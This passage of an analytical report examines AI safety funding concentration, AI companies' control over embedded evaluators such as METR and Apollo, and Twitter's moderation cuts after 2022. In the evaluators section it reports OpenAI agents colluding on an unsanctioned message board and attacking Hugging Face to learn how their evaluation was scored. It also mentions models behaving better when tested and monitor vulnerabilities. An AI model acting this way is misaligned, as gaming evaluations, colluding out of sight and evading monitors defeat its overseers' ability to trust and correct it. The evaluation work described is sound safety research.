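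Coefficient's main remedy has been to recruit other donors to fund its recommendations. It advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety, and says it can typically offer outside funders opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient has an interest in making this offer sound attractive, but its explanation is plausible: Good Ventures declines some good projects, and some policy groups work better with other backers. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.

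Whether this makes the field less concentrated depends on who chooses the grants. Coefficient now runs funds for individual causes that other donors can join, and *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* acknowledges that donors' preferences may shift spending between causes away from what Coefficient's staff think best. Within each fund, the same staff still assess the projects. Extra donors would protect grantees if Good Ventures left, but they would do little to correct the staff's blind spots.

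Habryka argued in the 2024 thread that a large new donor should set up a separate organisation, because staff at Open Philanthropy would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind whoever was paying. Moskovitz disagreed, saying that his apparent power came from the lack of other funding, not from formal control, and that he would happily leave the board. Resource dependence theory supports his account of where the power came from, but habits that staff formed under one patron could persist after they no longer depended on him.

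SFF, one of the separate funders, dates from 2019 and made 89 grants in 2025. It recruits temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two, which eases the shortage of grantmakers. But SFF itself depends on Tallinn, and its giving is not expected to grow in 2026 while the field's total triples. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who built SFF's process for choosing grants, described it as risk-averse and opinionated. SFF may therefore disappoint grantees who hoped a second funder would take the risks Good Ventures avoided.

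Longview has grown much faster. It designs giving plans for wealthy donors and runs its own funds, and it more than doubled the amount it moved in 2025. If the estimate for 2026 is right, it will move $350 million, more than a third of Coefficient's expected total. Among the alternatives to Coefficient, it now comes closest to being able to provide most of a mid-sized grantee's funding. Its money comes from many donors, and although any of them could change their mind, they are less likely to all do so at once than a single foundation is to change its mind.

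The other large newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. If it gives $250 million in 2026, it will do so with a staff of about two, while Coefficient has 70 people to give four times as much. Without the foundation, the effective number of funders expected for 2026 would be 2.1 instead of 2.6, so a good part of the improvement depends on a funder whose wealth is tied to an AI developer.

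### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

More money of this kind is coming. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Bradley Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Before the Anthropic listing, Berger predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Stan points out that the figure was a modelled projection that depended on both companies going public. Stan also points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how investors valued them.

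Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, the older and newer funders could lose money at the same time.

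The concentration index would not show this. Suppose the four largest funders expected in 2026 each held half their wealth in AI shares and cut their giving in line with their losses. An 80% fall in those shares would reduce their giving by 40%, and the field would lose $680 million of its $1,780 million. The index would improve slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36, because the largest funders would have shrunk the most. The holdings are hypothetical, but Open Philanthropy's losses in 2022, the year FTX failed, are a precedent for the danger. Gains have had the opposite effect. GiveWell had expected Coefficient's support to end in 2025, but reports that Coefficient renewed it partly because Good Ventures had more money available.

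A person Chen consulted suggested that safety funding might be worth much less if AI companies collapsed, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A crash would then be less worrying, because money tied to AI shares would be plentiful when AI was advancing fast and scarce only when there was less to fear. This holds only if share prices rise and fall with the level of danger. Chen raises the possibility of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case Anthropic's shareholders would lose their money while the risk continued elsewhere. Investors might also abandon a company because competitors had caught up with it, which would leave less money to monitor a larger number of dangerous systems.

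In a boom, donors' financial interests may steer safety work. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would lose money if an evaluator's findings delayed a major release, or if a campaign led to strict limits on training new models. Such a donor might still fund that work, since many people at AI companies are worried about what they are building. But grantees can see where a donor's wealth lies and may avoid topics that threaten it, much as Habryka feared under Good Ventures. The same concern applies to evaluators that take money or access directly from the companies they examine.

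The new donors may also think much like the old ones. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes many of Anthropic's newly rich staff as effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. He is a hostile critic of the movement and gives a broad impression without a count. If he is right, hundreds of new donors could still make similar funding decisions, especially if they take advice from the same few organisations.

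Donors could make their giving less dependent on share prices by selling their shares early and putting the proceeds in funds that hold other assets. They would also have to give up control over who receives the money to reduce the risk of steering. A pledge does neither, because until the donor hands over the shares, the gift's value still depends on the share price and someone who owns part of the company still chooses the recipient.

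## AI companies as patrons of safety teams and outside evaluators

AI companies also support safety work directly, and they can provide some things that philanthropists can't. A foundation can pay a researcher's salary, but only the developer can let that researcher examine a model before its release. Large experiments also need a lot of computing power, and developers own or have already reserved much of the supply.

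### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

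The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, although the company expected to keep buying more. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity when it makes such a promise, and doubles that every year. A team that gets 20 units every year will have 20% of the company's capacity in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, and about 5% over the whole period. If the promise instead means a single year's use of 20 units, spread over four years, the team gets 5 units a year, or about 1.3% of capacity over the whole period. The company could also give the team nothing until the fourth year and still keep its promise. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which of these it meant.

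Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Anonymous sources later went further, telling Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. Neither reply included the amount of computing power the team had received.

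Nobody could have enforced OpenAI's promise of computing power. It had no schedule, so a refusal in any one month did not break it. There was also no penalty for falling short, and no outside party had a contract to sue on. OpenAI kept control of the computing power, so the team had to compete for it with the people building products. The team couldn't save it up either, because unused chip time is lost. The strongest protest open to the team's leaders was to resign, and their resignations helped to end the team.

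A firmer promise would have set an amount for each quarter and let an outsider publish what the team received. The company could also have agreed to pay an independent research group for any shortfall. Even then, OpenAI would have employed the researchers and could have given them other work.

### METR's rules on company money

Outside evaluators are in a better position because the companies do not employ them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It began inside ARC, the research centre that returned its FTX grant, and became separate in December 2023.

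METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote under an earlier version of this rule that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees of the companies METR was assessing could therefore have supplied almost half of its income.

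Refusing this money makes hiring harder for METR, which, as Barnes explained, has to compete with AI companies' salaries for staff who might otherwise work there. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for joint work with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

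METR lists as supporters Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Longview's pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute. It does not list Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder. METR doesn't say how much each supporter gave, so outsiders can't calculate its concentration index, but it appears to have several funders who could each replace part of what another withdrew.

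The rule has gaps. It names employees but not investors, and METR receives money on the recommendation of SFF, whose patron, Jaan Tallinn, may have much of his wealth in AI. METR also accepts "significant free tokens" (free use of models) from the companies. It could pay to use public models, but nobody sells access to unreleased ones.

AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, has nearly the same policy. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its head, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for an audit of DeepMind. He has suggested that if auditing is to grow, companies could pay into a common pool, which would weaken the financial tie between an auditor and the company it examines.

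### The terms of access in late 2026

Early evaluators had little access and few rights. *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates OpenAI's support for independent testing to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. METR took part in that testing but did not regard it as an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, its findings were not formally expected to affect a release, and it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Two years later, it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

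By early 2026 the companies were giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

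The companies were less willing to give up control over publication. Stan (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

Two days later Anthropic announced its terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. According to the publication rules quoted by Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic gave up the right to veto reports and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified,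 as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has a defined task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Staff and time, where announced |
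|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a possible second test of its monitoring | |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | |

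The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

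Apollo also cannot publish what it learns by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. Some restriction is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken and would speak less freely if every remark might be published. But this one also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

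Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to host them. But he argued that access limited to particular tasks fell short of Altman's pledge. Under Anthropic's arrangement, METR can follow a lead from one part of the company to another, as an employee might. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within a single training run. If the worst problem is in a different run, METR could do excellent work and still miss it. A company can therefore steer an evaluation by setting its scope, without editing the report.

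METR's rules prevent either company from paying it, but they don't bind the other assessors. Goodfire's work for OpenAI looked to Mowshowitz much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that its client might buy has a financial incentive to please that client, which METR lacks.

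### What evaluators found with access

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test because the victim could see only part of what happened. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

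Hugging Face could find traces of the break-in on its own systems, but it would have had much more trouble learning how the agents had coordinated, how many had stayed out of the attack, or why the others had joined. Those findings matter for prevention because a developer that thought the agents wanted the answer keys might secure the keys but not change the message board. METR investigated after the attack, so its report is evidence that access helps explain an incident, but not that access would have prevented one.

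Evaluators have also used their access to look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee repeated the three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

Access to Anthropic's confidential risk report let METR compare the company's public statements with its private ones. In the public version, released in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low,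 but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it affected whether Anthropic had reached a point at which it had said it should be more alert. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

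METR later made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It compared the year from October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment for this work but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

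Readers could check very little of this work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding that information plausibly serves safety as well as Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

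Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it announced in October covered only a few narrow categories. This is probably because METR began the work in August, before the announcement. METR's next reports will be a better test of the narrower terms.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. This is an improvement on the non-disclosure agreements of 2023. But readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, and even people who saw all of it found much of it open to several interpretations. This makes METR's rules on money more important, because these readers also have to consider whether METR had a reason to shade its findings.

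### Access that the company can take back

The rules on money do not satisfy METR's critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

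The complaint about staffing has some merit. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That is enough time to study one question closely but too little to supervise a company, particularly one whose AI systems write most of its code.

Gyges' point about revocable access is harder to answer. METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can revoke its access. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the way regulators place resident examiners in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners home, because they work for a government with legal powers over it.

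Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting such invitations. Until recently, outside groups often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for a long time before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

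Apollo has an interest in this argument because wider use of embedded evaluators would bring it work, but the examples from OpenAI and Anthropic support the argument. They do not resolve Gyges's doubt that a company would keep an evaluator whose findings seriously harmed it. METR's published reports are only a mild test of this, because METR contradicted Anthropic about the warning threshold but agreed that the risk was low. A harder test would be a finding that gave the company reason to cancel a major release.

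Working with several AI companies does little to reduce an evaluator's dependence on each one for access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it would survive if one of them denied it access. But access to Anthropic's models doesn't help METR assess OpenAI's. Each company is the only source of access to its own unreleased models, so the concentration index for that access is always 1.

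An evaluator's main protection is the right to tell the public how it is being treated. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo soon needed that right. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers from Nightingale, an outside group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

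The Superalignment team had no comparable right, and the public learned of its difficulties only when its leaders left. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended an evaluator's access because of an unwelcome report, the evaluator could say so immediately, and the company would lose some of the credibility it hoped to gain from outside evaluation. This gives evaluators some power over the companies. But OpenAI's promise of computing power to the Superalignment team was public from the start, and publicity did not get the team what it was promised.

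A company may not need to expel an evaluator to be rid of it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI could end either relationship by not renewing it. Both AI developers have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, it does not entitle any particular evaluator to stay, so a company could replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one and still honor it.

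## Twitter's trust-and-safety staff after the 2022 sale

Twitter's trust-and-safety staff were less independent than the outside evaluators of AI companies, because they worked for the company they policed. When Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022, he gained control of its rules on abuse, the staff who applied them and the data on how well enforcement worked.

About 4,000 people worked on trust and safety at Twitter at the time. Some reviewed posts that users or software had flagged, while others wrote rules, investigated organised abuse or built the detection software. A public policy team dealt with governments and community groups, and a Trust and Safety Council of outside organisations advised on moderation.

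On 28 October Musk tweeted that Twitter would form a new moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints", and that it would make no major content decisions and reinstate no accounts until the council met. According to *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), Twitter soon restored Donald Trump's account and dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy. It announced a wider amnesty for banned accounts on 25 November and disbanded the Trust and Safety Council in December. By the end of May 2023 it had not set up another panel of outside experts, and nobody else had the authority to hold Musk to his promise.

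### What X told the Australian regulator

The most detailed staffing figures come from Australia, where the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can legally require companies to answer questions. It sent a notice on 21 June 2023 to X Corp., which owned Twitter and renamed the platform X a month later. The eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives these counts:

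| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety, Asia-Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| Trust and safety, Australia | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
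| Public policy, worldwide | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X reported 111 trust-and-safety staff in Asia-Pacific but more than 2,000 moderators there, so it is unclear whether the worldwide total of 4,062 includes all the moderators.

The regulator's press release, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, highlighted that the company had lost 56 of its directly employed moderators, more than half. Contractors made up 96% of all moderators, and the total number of moderators fell by 13%. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) gave a similar figure earlier, reporting that Musk fired half of all Twitter employees on 4 November 2022 but only 15% of the moderation team.

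The number of moderators kept falling. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September of 2024 or a later year puts the number of people in content moderation at 1,275. If X counted them the same way each time, that was 46% fewer than in May 2023 and 53% fewer than before the sale. A third had been in their current role for less than a year. The primary language was English for 1,117 of them, Spanish for 15 and Portuguese for 5.

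X also told the regulator that Twitter had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between 25 November 2022 and 31 May 2023, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct. Twitter did not monitor the returning users any more closely than others. The eSafety Commissioner understood the figure to cover only Australia. If so, Australia accounted for about a tenth of the 62,000 accounts that press reports said Twitter had reinstated worldwide. That share is surprisingly large, so one of the two figures may be incomplete or mislabelled.

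### Why losing engineers differs from losing reviewers

Twitter users published 375 million public tweets on 21 September 2022, far more than any team could read. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of that day's tweets were hateful, so a reviewer picking tweets at random would have to read about 345, on average, to find a hateful one.

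Software can shorten the search by scoring every tweet and showing reviewers the highest-scoring ones first. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, about half of the hateful tweets were among the top-scoring 3.2%. About one in 22 of the tweets in that group would be hateful. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages across languages, but it suggests that good ranking software can make each reviewer about fifteen times as productive.

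The software could not replace the reviewers. When Tonneau and colleagues let it decide alone, it either missed much of the hate or flagged large numbers of tweets that were merely rude or that quoted hateful language to criticise it. GPT-5.1, a much newer model, had the same problem. Moderators and engineers also depend on each other. X says that moderators' past decisions help to train its detection models, and that engineers investigate when a model's results suddenly change.

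Losing reviewers also does damage sooner than losing engineers, because unanswered reports start piling up at once. The engineers' software keeps running after they leave, and the damage appears later, as abusers change their wording or tactics and nobody updates the models. A contractor can supply new reviewers, but new engineers first have to understand systems whose builders have left.

Response times after the sale were consistent with a shortage of reviewers. The median time to answer a report about a hateful tweet rose from 10 hours to 12, and for direct messages it rose from 16 hours to 28. Twitter had no software to detect hateful conduct in direct messages, so it relied entirely on user reports and identified only 18 hateful messages in 16 months.

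Moderators may also have had more reports to handle. The regulator gives figures, which it describes as Australian, showing that reports of hateful conduct rose 23%, from about 3,100 a day before the sale to 3,800 a day after it. If reports rose as much elsewhere, each moderator had about 40% more to handle. The delays therefore do not show how well the same staff would have handled the old workload.

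### Abuse before and after the sale

Twitter was already leaving most hate speech online before Musk bought it. For a study by Tonneau and colleagues, trained native speakers used Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct to label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day five weeks before the sale. Five months after that day, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful ones. Twitter was much stricter about scams and adult content. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

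The follow-up took place in February 2023, so both the old and the new management had time to remove the tweets. But enforcement against hate was already weak before the sale. An earlier study, which Tonneau and colleagues cite, found that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month.

The longest study of what followed is *X under Musk's leadership*, by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) in PLOS ONE. They collected English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, sampling five random five-minute periods a day. To find hate, they searched for a list of slurs, then used a Google tool to discard posts that were not hostile enough or were mainly sexual. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand and found that 91 were clearly harmful. For comparison, they collected posts containing common words such as "thing".

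The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose about 50%, from 2,179 before the sale to 3,246 after it, while ordinary posts rose 8%. Leaving out the worst week reduced the increase to 44%. The hate sample had only about 3,000 posts, or some 40 a week, but the difference was too large to be explained by chance. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, which covered only the weeks around the sale, had already found a rise, so the later study's main contribution is to show that the rise lasted.

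Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, although Hickey and colleagues' abstract describes this as a doubling. Likes on ordinary posts rose much less, but the exact increase is less certain. The paper gives it as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%.

Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots". Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order, shared the same posts or were active at the same times. These accounts posted about as much after the sale as before. Bot scores, which estimate how automated an account looks, were higher in a random sample of 100 accounts taken after the sale than in one taken before, but they did not differ significantly when the sampling gave more weight to busy accounts. The evidence against Musk's claim of success is therefore stronger than the evidence that the problem got worse.

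None of this shows how much harm the staff cuts did, and Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim. Hate speech began rising just before the sale, before anyone had lost their job. Users may have been anticipating the looser moderation Musk had promised. The cuts, the amnesty and the loss of the advisory council came within weeks of one another, around the time of an American election. In April 2023, X deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, the same month a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a boycott and a wave of abuse.

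The earlier removal rate roughly limits how much weaker enforcement could have directly increased the number of hateful tweets left online. Suppose Twitter had been removing 20 of every 100 hateful tweets and then stopped. The number left online would rise from 80 to 100, or 25%, which is half the increase Hickey and colleagues measured. The rest would have to come from people posting more hateful tweets. Weaker enforcement could have contributed to that too, by leaving offenders on the platform or making them bolder.

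The increase also varied widely by type of slur. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, those with racist slurs by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by 30%. A shortage of moderators would probably have affected all three similarly, so much of the difference must have come from changes in the rules, the return of banned users or political events. The transgender policy changed only two months before the study ended, so that change can explain only part of the difference.

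Staff cuts may have mattered more for scams and adult content, which Twitter had seriously tried to remove. Hickey and colleagues found that posts tagged with stocks or cryptocurrencies, a common feature of spam, were declining before the sale but increased afterward. They call this a weak measure because many such posts are harmless. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* found ads for adult content getting past moderation, especially in languages other than English, but Twitter had also relaxed some of its rules on such ads.

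A better test would compare languages or regions that lost different shares of their moderators while the rules changed everywhere at once. Researchers would need data from X, and the owner who made the cuts could also make their effects harder to measure by restricting that data. X cut off Hickey and colleagues' access during their study.

### X's case

X's defence is partly that software can do much of the moderation. According to its transparency report, technology flags the vast majority of the accounts it suspends for promoting terrorism or child sexual exploitation. The software compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which needs human judgement only in a dispute. This is a good argument where the software has something definite to match, but a weaker one for hate speech, where Tonneau and colleagues found that automation without reviewers would leave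 more hate online and remove more legitimate speech.

X also prefers to label some hateful posts and restrict their reach instead of deleting them. In July 2023 it reported that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts, that labelled posts reached 81% fewer people, and that over a third of authors deleted their posts after being told about the label. If these figures are right, labelling can achieve much of what removal does while leaving authors free to speak. But users were posting about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages that Tonneau and colleagues studied, so 700,000 labels would cover only about three days of such tweets.

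Musk and X also claimed that people were seeing less hate overall. Hickey and colleagues had no figures for views before the sale, so they used likes as an imperfect substitute. The average hateful post received 13% more likes after the sale, compared with 7% for an ordinary post. If X labelled too few hateful posts, it could be right about the posts it labelled but wrong about hate on the platform as a whole.

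Some of the evidence from Australia supports X, formerly Twitter. The company agreed with 0.86% of reports of hateful conduct before the sale and 0.75% afterwards. The regulator saw no significant difference in how the company treated reports. The cuts had therefore not made reviewers noticeably more lenient by May 2023, though reviewers had rejected more than 99% of reports both before and after the sale.

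X also uses Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a correction only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, which makes it harder for one political camp to control the notes. The system needs few staff, and Meta adopted a similar one when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. But a note only adds information to a public post. It does nothing about threatening private messages, and removing an illegal image takes someone with the authority to do it.

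### What the law could make the owner do

The Australian notice forced X to disclose its cuts but not to reverse them. The regulator extended the deadline twice, and some of X's answers were still "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant". X later corrected some of them, and the regulator issued a formal notice of non-compliance. It had imposed a penalty of A$610,500 over an earlier set of questions about child sexual abuse material. X did not pay, challenged the penalty in the Federal Court and later appealed to the court's full bench, according to MLex's *Reporting notice about online safety standards*.

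A US order that predated the sale gave employees a reason to resist Musk on privacy and security. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle government allegations that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied for account security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also required it to run a privacy and security programme and have outsiders assess it. The order remained in force after the sale. In December 2022 Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to internal systems. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees had instead arranged for colleagues to look up material for the writers.

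The FTC order helped because it set specific duties and because Twitter still employed people who understood them. Another round of dismissals could have removed those people. The order also protected only users' personal data, so it gave nobody grounds to object to the loss of moderators.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with abuse more directly. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The platforms must also publish moderation data twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

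The law does not specify how many moderators a platform needs. In its 2025 risk assessment, X described its measures as "proportional to X's capacity", but X's owner sets that capacity. If regulators accepted this standard, an owner could reduce the company's legal duties by dismissing the people who carried them out.

The European Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, in the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and its advertising archive was not transparent enough. X had also failed to give researchers proper access to public data. Better access would help outsiders measure the effects of the staff cuts, but none of the three breaches concerned the number of staff or how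 quickly they dealt with abuse.

X has partly complied with the decision. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted its proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). But X was also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support its case, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission had never published the decision, and the public could read it only because a US House of Representatives committee released it, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

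Fines also have to be likely before they change an owner's calculation. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate would cost about 1.3% of the platform's annual revenue. A maximum DSA fine would cost far more in the year it was imposed, but if the Commission imposed one every five years, the average would be 1.2% of revenue a year, slightly less than the moderation. The comparison is rough, because the estimate covers English posts worldwide and a company might face other penalties. It still suggests that an owner who cared only about money could reasonably take the risk.

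The European Commission may be moving closer to addressing staffing. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Its suggested remedies included giving human reviewers adequate training and resources (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, regulators would have a precedent for treating too few reviewers as a breach, though Meta can still contest the finding and would be free to propose other remedies.

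### Grok and the new owners

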